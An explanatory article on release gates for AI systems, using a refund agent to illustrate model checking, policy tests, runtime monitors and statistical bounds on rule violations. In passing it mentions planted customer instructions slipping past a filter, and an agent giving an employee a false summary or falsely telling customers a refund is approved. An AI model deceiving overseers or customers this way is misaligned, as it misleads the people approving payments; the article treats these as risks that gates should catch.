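# Release gates for AI systems: formal checks, policy tests, runtime conformance, signed artifacts and independent approval

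## What a release gate is and what it controls in an AI system

A release gate is a step in a software pipeline that blocks a change until stated conditions hold. Software companies have long used such gates, mostly to keep code that fails its tests from reaching customers. AI systems are harder to gate because their behaviour depends on much more than code and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A demanding gate for an AI system requires five things: a design that a program has searched for rule violations, passing tests of the rules, evidence that the running system follows the design, signatures on everything that ships, and approval by someone other than the change's author.

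Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can call software tools as well as write replies. The agent can issue refunds of $100 or less on its own, but larger refunds need a human employee's approval. Version 1 is live, and the team has written version 2, which changes the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and the refund tool (the code that moves the money), but not the model. The team doesn't intend to alter the approval rule, but either change could break it. The reworded prompt may lead the model to call the tool before anyone has approved the refund, and the rewritten tool may pay out without checking for approval.

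### From commit to production

Version 2 begins as edits on an engineer's machine. The engineer records those edits in the team's shared repository as a commit, which then enters a mostly automatic pipeline. Continuous integration (CI) means building and testing every change as it arrives. Continuous delivery (CD) means keeping the result ready to release and moving it into production, where customers use it. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024), guidance from the US standards institute, describes the pipeline as a series of stages that build, package, test and deploy code from one or more repositories.

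Google Cloud has published an account of how changes to its own products reach release, and a change can be stopped at many points along the way. A major change needs a design document, which every expert reviewer must approve before implementation starts. Automated tests run while the engineer writes the code, and then a second person reviews it. If the engineer makes substantial edits after that review, the approval lapses. Slower tests follow in staging environments. The rollout proceeds in waves, starting with a few copies of the service, and typically takes a week. At each step, an automated check compares updated copies with untouched ones, and a failure pauses or reverses the rollout.

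Some of the most important gates control changes to the release pipeline itself. Google's *Release Engineering* lists the operations that the company restricts to particular people, which include specifying the steps of the release process and changing a project's build configuration, as well as approving code and deploying releases. These restrictions matter because anyone who can edit the list of required tests can remove the ones a release would fail. Google also reruns its unit tests on the release branch, where late fixes can produce a combination of code that exists nowhere else, so that the results apply to the code that will ship.

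Common tools already offer gates of this sort. *Deployments and environments*, part of the documentation for the code-hosting service GitHub, describes how a deployment job waits until its protection rules pass. A team can name up to six required reviewers, one of whom must approve, and can forbid the person who started a deployment from approving it. That ban is optional, and administrators can bypass the rules unless the team turns the bypass off. The default settings can therefore catch an engineer's mistake but won't stop an administrator from skipping the review.

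A gate controls only the changes that pass through it, so NIST advises engineers not to change running software by hand, but to change the relevant code and trigger a new release. *Statement 32*, part of the Australian government's guidance to its agencies on AI systems, takes a similar approach to models. It calls for agencies to test every commit or merge, halt on critical errors, and keep unverified changes from failed runs out of production. It makes allowance for training that would take a lot of computing to repeat.

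### A function from evidence to a decision

Put abstractly, a gate is a function *g* that takes the evidence *E* about one particular version and returns one of three decisions:

*g*(*E*) ∈ {allow, block, refer to a person}

The evidence consists of items such as test results, signatures and approvals. Writing the gate this way forces a decision about what happens when some of it is missing. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. It has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". A test case with no measurements is not evaluable, and one such case prevents promotion of the whole run. When an AI judge returns a malformed score, the software sends the case to a person. Treating that score as zero would make a judging error look like a severe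 failure of the system being tested. A gate that can only allow, block or refer has to treat "not evaluable" as a block or a referral. The shop's gate therefore cannot return "allow" if the logs from version 2's trial runs never arrived.

A release gate's decision must also be binding. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leave the action possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. Two of Jarmak's own systems failed to enforce their decisions. In one, scripts could bypass a queue meant for human approval when components were missing. In the other, a check meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault stopped enforcing anything when a required program was absent. Engineers call this failing open. Two cases from one engineer don't show how common the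 problem is, but they suggest a simple way to test a gate, which is to remove each of its dependencies in a contained environment and see whether a rejected change still gets through.

An evaluation, by contrast, only measures. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, includes a measure of drift between consecutive versions:

*D* = Pr[ *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) ]

In this formula, *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* of the system chooses for request *x*, such as answering, escalating or authorising an action. If versions 1 and 2 of the refund agent choose different outcomes on 30 of 1,000 test requests, the estimate of *D* is 0.03. This doesn't show whether version 2 is better or worse, since all thirty changes may be improvements. The measure becomes part of a gate when someone attaches a rule to it, for example that any changed outcome on a request above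 $100 goes to a person. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a production chat system with three layers of tests, each of which produces a recommendation to promote, hold or roll back. The team has wired only one layer into the pipeline as an automated gate. The other two are evaluations, even though they produce recommendations, because people use their reports to make release decisions.

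Monitors act after release. Google Cloud keeps monitoring its services after a rollout ends, and it instructs staff to reverse a recent rollout if they cannot rule it out as the cause of an incident. This offers limited protection for a refund agent, because a rollback restores the software but does not recover money already paid out. A canary is partly a gate and partly a monitor. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation, that helps decide whether to proceed. It gates the rest of the rollout, but customers in the canary group have already been exposed to the change.

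"Approval" can also mean permission for a single action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes agents that pause before a consequential action until a person confirms it. The shop's $100 rule works this way, with an employee approving one refund at a time. Authority to approve a $150 refund doesn't include authority to approve version 2, because that decision covers every refund version 2 will handle.

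### The release bundle

A release gate for an AI system allows or blocks the release bundle, which is everything that determines how the released system behaves. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are one part of the bundle. Changing any other part can change the system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

| Part of the bundle | In the refund agent | A change that alters behaviour |
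| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Instructions on when to seek approval | An edit drops the sentence about approval |
| Retrieved documents | The shop's refund policy | The index returns last year's policy |
| Tools | The refund function | The new version expects cents where the old one took dollars |
| Permissions | The credentials the tool uses | A new credential has no upper limit |
| Filters | Checks on incoming and outgoing text | A looser filter passes a customer's planted instructions to the model |
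| Code | The loop that carries out the model's tool calls | A retry after a timeout pays the same refund twice |
| Serving configuration | Randomness of replies, length of text the model can take in | A shorter limit cuts off the start of the prompt |

According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, the system prompt sets an assistant's identity, tools, output format and behaviour when refusing or escalating, and is the main control that product teams have. Changes elsewhere in the bundle can also affect performance. Jarmak reports an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which ten rounds of changes to the software around a model raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of agents, from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. The gains came from tools, memory and connecting software rather than from the system prompt alone. This is a benchmark result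 from one team, so the direction of the effect probably generalises better than its size.

Behaviour can get worse in the same way. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) examined an advisory chatbot whose operators rebuilt its document index every week without reassessing it. Over three rebuilds in six weeks, its hallucination rate (the share of answers with invented content) rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The operators also edited the prompt template three times in eight weeks. Version control recorded each edit, but none triggered a compliance review. This case shows why a gate that runs only when the weights change is inadequate, though it is a single deployment that Paul and Nandy used to test their own framework, so it doesn't establish how often such drift happens.

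A gate that runs only when code changes also misses changes made through configuration. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a design in which updates to prompts, retrieval and workflows ship as configuration, without a new code deployment. This lets a team improve the agent quickly, but the gate must then cover configuration changes too. Google similarly treats configuration changes in ordinary software as a potential source of instability. It keeps configuration in its main repository under strict review and sometimes packages it with the program it configures.

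Evidence therefore applies only to the bundle that was tested. Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that, in traditional software engineering, a change in software, hardware, configuration or environment can invalidate an earlier claim about reliability. Good results for version 1 of the refund agent do not carry over to version 2 by default, even though both use the same weights.

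### When the supplier can change the model

Many companies rent a model over the internet, and the supplier can update it without changing its name or address. The update creates no commit in the customer's repository, so the customer's pipeline doesn't run and its release gate can't block the update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) collects examples. In a 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic described three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to its programming interface, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023.

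A single model name can cover services that behave differently. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far xAI's Grok 4 would validate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, its scores on the public website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. The mean through the programming interface was 24.8 both times. xAI had documented no version change. The study infers an unannounced configuration change, and a post citing xAI insiders about a new system prompt is consistent with this, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

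Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer company write down the behaviour it requires, group its tests by risk, and adopt a model update only if every group meets its threshold. This works as a gate when the company chooses when to adopt the update, for instance because the supplier offers fixed, dated versions. If the supplier updates the model silently, the company can only repeat the tests on a schedule and discover a change after it has reached its own customers, so the tests act as a monitor instead of a gate. It is also difficult to tell a real change from noise. In their small trial, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a change in the supplier's infrastructure, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain the result about as well. They acknowledge that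 customer companies lack the information to separate the causes.

For a rented model, "release" covers both the shop's release of version 2 and the supplier's release of whatever model answers version 2's requests. The tests can also change if they rely on a rented AI judge. Zeloni and colleagues validate each judge for an exact model version and repeat the validation when that version changes.

### Public release, internal deployment and training

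A company that trains its own models can place gates earlier than public release. It can place one before the training run starts and another before its staff or automated systems use the model, which they often do before customers. The available evidence differs at each gate.

Before a training run starts, there are no new weights to test. A gate at that point has to rely on the plan for the data and training tasks, the isolation of any environment in which the model will act, and the security of the resulting weights, along with results from smaller or earlier models. By internal deployment, there is a model to test. Its users are fewer and better known than the public, but it may gain access to source code, credentials or the release pipeline, and a gate that applies only to public release leaves all of this internal use uncontrolled. Public release opens the system to strangers, some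 of whom will try to make it misbehave. If the developer publishes the weights for download, it can no longer practically recall the model.

The shop doesn't train any models, so it has no training run to gate. It may let its staff try version 2 before customers do. If real money can move during that trial, the trial needs a gate too.

### What the five requirements ask of version 2

- Model checking: the team writes a precise specification of the refund process, and a program searches every state it can reach, within set bounds, for one in which a refund above $100 goes out without approval.
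- Policy tests: the written refund rules must give the right answer on cases such as $100.00 and $100.01, and repeated runs of the model with its new prompt must break those rules no more often than a stated limit.
- Conformance: recorded runs of version 2, with the new prompt and the new tool in place, must contain only steps that the specification allows.
- Signatures: each part of the bundle must match a signed fingerprint, so that the shop can verify that production runs the version it tested.
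- Approval: the person answerable for the refund limit, who wrote no part of version 2, must agree to the release of that exact bundle.

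## Model checking the rules around an AI model

The first of the five requirements for version 2 is model checking, which searches a design, within set bounds, for states that break a rule. The "model" here is the specification, a formal description of the design, not an AI model. The refund agent's specification covers the process around the language model: who can approve a refund, what the refund tool checks before it pays, and what happens when a customer changes a request halfway through.

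### States, transitions and properties

A state is one complete set of values for the variables in the specification. Three variables are enough to describe a single refund:

- its status, which is requested, approved, refused or paid
- its amount, which is $50, $150 or $900
- the amount an employee approved, which is none, $50, $150 or $900

A transition is a step from one state to the next, such as an approval or a payment. For each kind of step, the engineer writes down when it can happen and which variables it changes. TLA+ is a widely used language for such specifications. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, give its basic form as

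*Init* ∧ □[*Next*]ᵥ

*Init* lists the permitted starting states, *Next* lists the permitted steps, □ means "always", and *v* stands for the variables. The formula describes a system that starts in a permitted state and then either takes permitted steps or leaves its variables unchanged.

The engineer also writes the properties that the design should have. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) divides these into safety properties, which limit what the system may do, and liveness properties, which require it to do something eventually. An invariant is a safety property that must hold in every reachable state, such as "no refund above $100 goes out unless an employee approved that amount." An example of a liveness property is "every request eventually ends in payment or refusal." A short sequence of steps can violate an invariant, but a liveness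 violation is a run in which the required event never happens. In a finite specification, such a run gets stuck or repeats a loop forever.

TLC, the usual checker for TLA+, starts with a queue of initial states. It takes a state from the queue, applies every step possible there, checks the invariants in each new state, and adds the new states to the queue. Once the queue is empty, TLC has visited every reachable state. It normally searches breadth-first, covering all states one step from the start before any two steps away, so the counterexample it reports is usually among the shortest.

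### A refund that changes after approval

Suppose the first draft of the new refund tool relies on a simple "approved" flag, which here is the status of the refund. The draft has four kinds of step:

- Approve: an employee marks a requested refund as approved, and the specification records the amount.
- Refuse: an employee refuses a requested refund.
- Amend: the customer changes the amount of a requested or approved refund.
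- Pay: the tool pays any approved refund, and any requested refund of $100 or less.

Each step looks reasonable alone. TLC would nevertheless find a sequence like this one:

| Step | Status | Amount | Approved amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer requests $150 | requested | $150 | none |
| Employee approves | approved | $150 | $150 |
| Customer amends to $900 | approved | $900 | $150 |
| Tool pays | paid | $900 | $150 |

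The last state breaks this invariant:

*status* = paid ∧ *amount* > 100 ⇒ *approved amount* = *amount*

In words, if the tool has paid more than $100, the approved amount must equal the amount paid. The shop's ordinary tests could easily miss this bug because it appears only when a refund is amended between approval and payment. A test that approves a refund and pays it would pass, and so would one that amends the refund before approval.

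The wording of the invariant matters too. If the team had written "every refund above $100 that the tool pays has an approval", the draft would have passed, because an employee did approve the refund. That invariant repeats the condition the flawed tool already checks.

An obvious repair is to have the tool compare the two amounts before paying a refund above $100. The invariant now holds, but a refund amended from $150 to $900 after approval gets stuck. The tool won't pay it, and an employee can't approve it again because the Approve step works only on refunds with the status "requested". The refund stays stuck unless the customer changes the amount again. This breaks the liveness property, which a check of the invariant alone wouldn't reveal.

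A better repair also makes every amendment cancel the approval and return the refund to "requested". The same sequence then ends with a $900 request waiting for an employee. The liveness property still holds only if employees eventually answer, the agent eventually pays what they approve, and the customer eventually stops changing the amount. Without these assumptions, TLC could report an endless loop of approvals and amendments as a counterexample.

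### State explosion, bounds and abstraction

Four statuses, three amounts and four values of the approved amount give at most 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations for one refund. The draft design can reach 25 of them, four of which break the invariant. The fully repaired design can reach only 13. With several independent refunds, the numbers multiply:

| Refunds | Possible combinations | Reachable in the repaired design |
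| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 13 |
| 2 | 2,304 | 169 |
| 3 | 110,592 | 2,197 |
| 5 | 254,803,968 | 371,293 |

This growth is called state explosion. Engineers limit it with bounds, such as "at most five refunds", and with abstraction, which leaves out detail that shouldn't affect the property. The three dollar amounts are an abstraction. If the specification allowed every amount in cents up to $1,000, a single refund would have about 40 billion combinations. But the design only compares an amount with $100 and with the approved amount, so one value below the limit and two different values above it cover the cases that matter here. They don't test the boundary, so catching a tool that wrongly requires approval at exactly $100 would take a separate test.

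A passing result covers only the cases within the search's bounds. Suppose the shop also wants the agent to pay out no more than $100 per order without approval. An agent that issues $50 refunds breaks this rule with the third, so a search limited to two refunds per order would miss the violation. To write the specification, the shop would at least have to decide whether its limit applies to each refund or to each order.

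Abstraction can also hide bugs. The specification treats payment as a single step, but the real tool compares the amounts and then contacts a payment company. If the customer amends the refund in between and the tool reads the amount again before sending the money, $900 can go out on an approval for $150. TLC can find this bug only if the specification splits payment into two steps. Newcombe and colleagues list this kind of detail, the granularity of concurrency, among those that ordinary design documents often omit.

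If the search runs out of time or memory before it finishes, the gate should treat the result as "not evaluable". It should also record the search bounds with every pass, so that whoever approves the release can see how far the search went.

### What holds whatever the language model does

The refund process suits model checking because it has a few variables with a few values each, and because the shop can state its rule exactly. The same is true of many permissions, approval procedures and arrangements for several agents to share resources. The text that a language model writes has neither property. If a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from 100,000 options, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token replies. Even if a checker could search them all, nobody has a formula for whether a reply misleads a customer.

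The specification therefore treats the language model as a component that may take any available action at any time, without trying to predict which it will take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify such agents, calls this a non-deterministic oracle. The real model can only follow one of the sequences of actions open to it, so if none of those sequences breaks the invariant, the model can't break it either.

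For the shop, this means a badly worded prompt, a hostile customer or a confused model cannot cause an unapproved $900 refund, provided the tool matches the specification and the model has no other way to move money. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model or its prompt, so it still holds if the shop changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model without notice. A change to the tool, the agent's permissions or the approval process requires a new check.

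The guarantee leaves many failures uncovered. The AI model may promise a refund and never issue it, or be rude to the customer. It may also give an employee a false summary that persuades them to approve $900, and the approval would still be valid under the specification. Liveness is also difficult to guarantee, because a component with unrestricted behavior may do nothing.

In probabilistic model checking, engineers can instead attach probabilities to the model's choices and calculate the chance of reaching a bad state. The result is only as accurate as those probabilities, which may change with the prompt or the customers.

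Researchers can also verify some properties of neural networks directly, for networks far smaller than today's language models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which each task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A typical task takes one picture of a handwritten digit, *x*, and asks whether small changes to its pixels can alter the network's answer:

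for all *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, class(*x*′) = class(*x*)

The benchmarks include image classifiers and networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. Because of rounding, an input close to the boundary can violate a property in one piece of software and satisfy it in another, so the organisers had to fix the exact software version used to check claimed counterexamples. A property such as "the agent never misleads a customer" is much harder to express, because no simple region of inputs or simple condition on the outputs defines it.

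### Amazon's experience

The best-known industrial account of model checking comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which began using TLA+ in 2011. Newcombe and colleagues reported that by 2015 seven teams had used it on ten large systems. Their main example is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already tested the code with simulated network failures, run long stress tests and written informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification. TLC found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, which took 35 steps in its shortest form. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug.

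In another case, the team already knew about a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ wrote a specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. He then added the fix that the team had designed and reviewed, and TLC showed that the problem could still occur by another route. A stronger fix passed the check. This is especially relevant to release gates because human reviewers had approved a fix that didn't work.

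Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) described more methods and more of the difficulties. The 2015 article had said that engineers could get useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks, but as use spread beyond the first teams, many struggled with its mathematical style. AWS turned to P, a language that describes a system as state machines exchanging messages, and used it to check a major redesign of its S3 storage service. The early enthusiasts were probably not typical engineers, so a company that adopts TLA+ today should expect a harder time than the 2015 article suggests.

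AWS has gone beyond bounded search and used mathematical proof for some security boundaries. Brooker and Desai describe Cedar, a language for writing permission rules. Its developers proved that one implementation has a set of security properties, then tested the faster production version against it. Such proofs take much more work than bounded search, but they aren't limited to small cases such as five refunds or three amounts.

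The company's own engineers wrote these accounts and chose which cases to describe, and there is no comparison group of teams that spent the same effort on testing. The accounts show that model checking can find serious design bugs that skilled people have missed, but they are weaker evidence of how much a small shop would gain. Someone could check the 13 states of the repaired refund process by hand, but a checker becomes more useful as retries, simultaneous requests and additional agents make the possible sequences hard to imagine.

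AWS also found problems that the method doesn't address well. A brief slowdown can make customers' software retry its requests, which adds load and slows the servers further, until the service becomes unusable without any logical error. When engineers ask how they can tell that the code matches the verified design, Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know". By 2023, AWS had built a tool that separately checks a system's logs against its specification.

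### TraceFix and coordination between agents

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) applied model checking to language-model agents that work at the same time. Such agents can deadlock, where each waits for something another will never do, or livelock, where they stay busy but make no progress.

TraceFix starts with a description of a task in ordinary language. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists the agents, the resources they share and the messages they may send. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a more program-like notation that translates into TLA+. Wherever an agent has a choice, such as approving a document or asking for revisions, Claude writes an "either/or" and TLC explores both branches. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the counterexample and revises the steps. The final version goes into each agent's prompt. While the agents run, a monitor blocks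 any message or use of a shared resource that the design doesn't allow.

The researchers wrote 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Thirty designs (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, including only 4 of the 16 for hard tasks, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Twenty of the 29 repair attempts addressed deadlocks. In one task, seven agents were to write a survey paper together. TLC found a 97-step sequence in which the data analyst finished its work and stopped, and a reviewer then asked for a revision. A researcher agent sent the analyst a new request, which the analyst would never read, and three other agents were left waiting. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

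Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks in simulation, using four ways of coordinating the agents. This table gives the results with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, over 432 runs of each:

| Coordination | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified design in prompts, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
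| Verified design in prompts, without that monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Central mediator that controls all coordination | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but completed fewer tasks than the monitored agents, because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A gate that measured only safety would rank the mediator higher, even though more than half its runs left something unfinished.

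This comparison mostly measures the effect of enforcement at run time, since the agents without the monitor also had prompts based on the verified design. A separate experiment on 15 tasks gives a better estimate of what the checking contributed. The researchers kept the monitor and compared designs that had passed TLC with versions that had failed. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 14.1% of runs with the passing designs and 31.1% with the failing ones, and average completion was 82.1% and 72.6% respectively. Some failures remained, partly because the monitor doesn't force agents to take their steps in the verified order.

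The final pass rate was perfect, but some of the designs that passed covered less of the original task, because repairs sometimes simplified retries and branches when TLC ran out of time. TLC normally allowed at most three waiting messages per channel and reported any more as a violation. The researchers reran five of the most message-heavy tasks with limits of three, five and seven. Four passed every time, but the fifth exceeded a five-minute time limit even at three, so its earlier pass probably relied on a tighter bound or a simpler design. The researchers also wrote the tasks themselves, and they didn't check liveness because some loops are legitimate, such as a reviewer who keeps asking for changes. The results are good evidence that counterexamples help repair coordination, but weaker evidence of how often the method would succeed on another company's agents.

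### When the specification itself is wrong

A checker can only compare a design with the properties someone wrote, so a dangerous design can pass if those properties are too weak. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint on verifying agents, contains a rule that human confirmation must follow a critical action within *k* steps. If the critical action is the payment itself, the agent can pay $900 and then ask for confirmation without breaking this rule. The shop needs a rule that requires approval before the payment and for the same amount.

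AI-written specifications make the problem more pressing because they can look convincing to people who can't easily judge them. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), Hillel Wayne examined a project with AI-generated specifications in TLA+ and Alloy, another specification language. The Alloy file didn't run, and its properties were true by definition. It defined a rule that software may import data if the data is signed or the policy allows unsigned data, and then checked that software may import signed data. Wayne, who uses and teaches these methods professionally, says he sees this in almost every AI-written specification. In the refund example, the equivalent would be a payment step that always sets "approved" to true, followed by a check that every paid refund has been approved.

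A specification can also be sound but describe the wrong system. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, a team describes asking Claude to specify how the program Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. The result passed the syntax check and ran through TLC, but it resembled the specification in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *SysMoBench*, which tested AI on 11 real systems. The best models did well on small systems, such as a simple lock, but had limited success with large ones.

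Bisharat and colleagues report much lower success when they asked 30 language models to write TLA+ from plain-language comments. The highest rates for any prompting method were 26.6% of attempts with valid syntax and 8.6% passing TLC. The TLC figure probably understates what current models can do, because three of the four prompting methods scored zero, which the researchers attribute to missing modules and conflicts between working directories. They tested the commercial models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude models from 2025, with only one of those three methods. Claude Opus 4.6's results in TraceFix suggest that newer models with structured instructions can write specifications that run, though the two studies set different tasks and a specification can run without checking anything important.

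Some evidence points the other way. In 2025, Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* relayed a claim by Cheng Huang that Microsoft's Azure had used language models to derive a specification from existing code and had found a production bug with it. Huang was already an expert in such specifications, which may partly explain the success. Wayne warned in March 2026 that his criticism might soon be out of date.

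Specifications can be wrong, so they are worth testing, but a team without one still relies on unwritten assumptions about approvals. One test is to have two people write specifications separately. Newcombe and colleagues describe two AWS engineers who did this for the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same bug. The shop can also reintroduce a known bug by restoring the draft design that ignores the approved amount. If TLC still reports a pass, the invariant isn't catching the bug. The gate can run this test automatically whenever someone edits the specification. The person responsible for the refund limit needs to review the invariant, because an engineer who can weaken it can make almost any design pass.

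## Policy tests of written rules and of model behaviour

The model-checked specification states when a refund may be issued, but the refund tool needs that rule in a form it can apply to each request, and the language model needs instructions that it will follow. Engineers call checks on either one "policy tests". A test of a written rule sends a request to a program and compares the answer with the correct one, with the same result every time. A test of the model puts it in a conversation and checks whether it follows a rule. The model may follow the rule 99 times and break it on the hundredth, so this test can only estimate how often the model breaks it.

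Version 2 needs tests of both the written rules and the model's behaviour. A written rule can stop the tool from paying $400 without approval, but it can't stop the model from telling a customer that an employee has approved $400 when nobody has.

### Rules written as code

A policy engine is a program that takes a request and a set of written rules and returns a decision. Version 2's refund tool would send it the amount and any approval, and would pay only if the decision was "allow". Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used engine whose rules are in a language called Rego. Cedar, the permission language from AWS, does the same job. In OPA, the shop's rule could look like this:

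```
default allow := false

allow if input.amount <= data.refunds.limit
allow if input.amount == input.approved_amount
```

The first line denies every request that no later line allows (default denial). The second allows refunds up to a limit set in a separate data file. The third allows a refund of any size if an employee approved exactly that amount.

Cedar always denies by default, a property that AWS has proved mathematically. In OPA, whoever writes the rules chooses the default. The example in *lint test policy*, a guide from the British research facility Diamond Light Source, sets it to false, while a sample policy in Aserto's *Testing Rego policies* sets it to true. If the shop copied the second pattern, its tool would pay every refund that no rule covered.

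*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file for each agent in which every rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation. The shop would use escalation for a large refund that nobody has approved yet. A validator rejects files with missing sections or with an expiry date earlier than the start date. It checks only the form, so it would accept a limit of either $100 or $1,000. To catch a wrong limit, the shop needs tests that specify the correct results.

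### Four tests of the refund rule

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes a framework for such tests. They usually come in pairs, as in the examples on ManKier's *opa-test* manual page, where one test asserts that the rules allow a request and another asserts that they don't. Four tests cover the obvious ways to get the refund rule wrong, all using requests that lack an employee's approval.

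| Request | Right answer | Mistake the test catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100.00 | allow | The rule uses "less than" instead of "at most" |
| $100.01 | deny | The code rounds to whole dollars first |
| No amount | deny | The rule blocks large refunds and lets everything else through |
| $100.01, using the live threshold file | deny | Someone has raised the limit |

The first two check the exact boundary, which the specification's three sample amounts skipped.

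In Rego, a comparison with a missing field has no value, so if a request omits the amount, neither "allow" line applies and the default denies the refund. If the team had instead allowed refunds in general and forbidden those above $100 without approval, the prohibition wouldn't apply and the refund would go through. The same can happen in Cedar, even though it denies requests by default. When a rule produces an error, Cedar leaves that rule out of the decision, so it ignores a prohibition that reads a missing amount, and a broad permission can then allow the refund. The Cedar security guide warns developers about this and recommends checking rules against a schema, which lists the fields a request should have.

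An amount can also be present but empty. Rego sorts the empty value, null, before every number, so it treats null as less than 100 and the three-line rule above would allow the refund. The team should add a condition that the amount is a number greater than zero. The right result for an empty value depends on the rule. The shop wants an empty refund amount to trigger a denial, but Newton's *Testing policies*, the documentation for a commercial policy product, has a test in which an empty risk score must not trigger one.

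The threshold file needs its own test because someone can change the policy by editing the file without touching a rule. Unit tests often supply their own data, as Newton's do, so they would still pass if someone raised the live limit to $1,000. The shop therefore needs two tests. The first supplies a limit of $50 and checks that a $75 refund is denied, which confirms that the rule reads the file instead of using a fixed 100. The second loads the live file and checks that a $100.01 refund is denied. Anyone who raises the limit must then also change the second test, and that edit should go to the person responsible for the refund limit.

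Paul and Nandy used rules of this kind to check compliance with the EU AI Act, with 43 criteria in all. On the advisory chatbot, their checks reproduced all eight findings of a manual audit and took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures. Paul and Nandy tried the method on only two systems, and they caution that a pass certifies only the encoded criteria. Some of their rules compare a measurement, such as the share of attacks that the chatbot resisted, with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but the result is only as reliable as the measurement, which comes from a model whose behaviour varies.

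### Estimating how often the model breaks a rule

Take the rule that the agent must never tell a customer that a refund above $100 has approval before an employee has given it. The team runs *n* test conversations and finds no violation. Let *p* be the true probability of a violation in one conversation. If the runs are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

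(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*. The last column below applies it to 2,000 real conversations about large refunds.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | False promises per 2,000 conversations at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 518 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
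| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The bound is the highest rate that remains plausible after a clean result. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. Ten clean runs, about what an engineer might try by hand, are compatible with a model that breaks the rule in a quarter of conversations. In *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025) propose letting an AI agent run deployments with almost full autonomy after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations. By the same arithmetic, that record is compatible with a violation rate as high as 3%.

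One violation in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. To support a 1% limit with one violation, the team would need about 470 runs, and it has to set the plan before it sees the results. If a model breaks the rule 1% of the time, it will pass a single 300-run test about 5% of the time. If an engineer can rerun a failed test, up to five attempts in all, the same model will pass about 22% of the time. The pipeline should therefore record every attempt and count the runs together.

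A strict limit also blocks good versions. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of producing at least one violation in 300 runs. If the shop would accept a 0.1% rate, it should allow one or two violations and test with more runs.

### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones the agent will have with customers. Suppose 2% of customers claim that an employee has already approved their refund, and the model breaks the rule for half of them but for no one else. Its overall violation rate is 1%, but a test set without such customers will show no violations however many times the team runs it.

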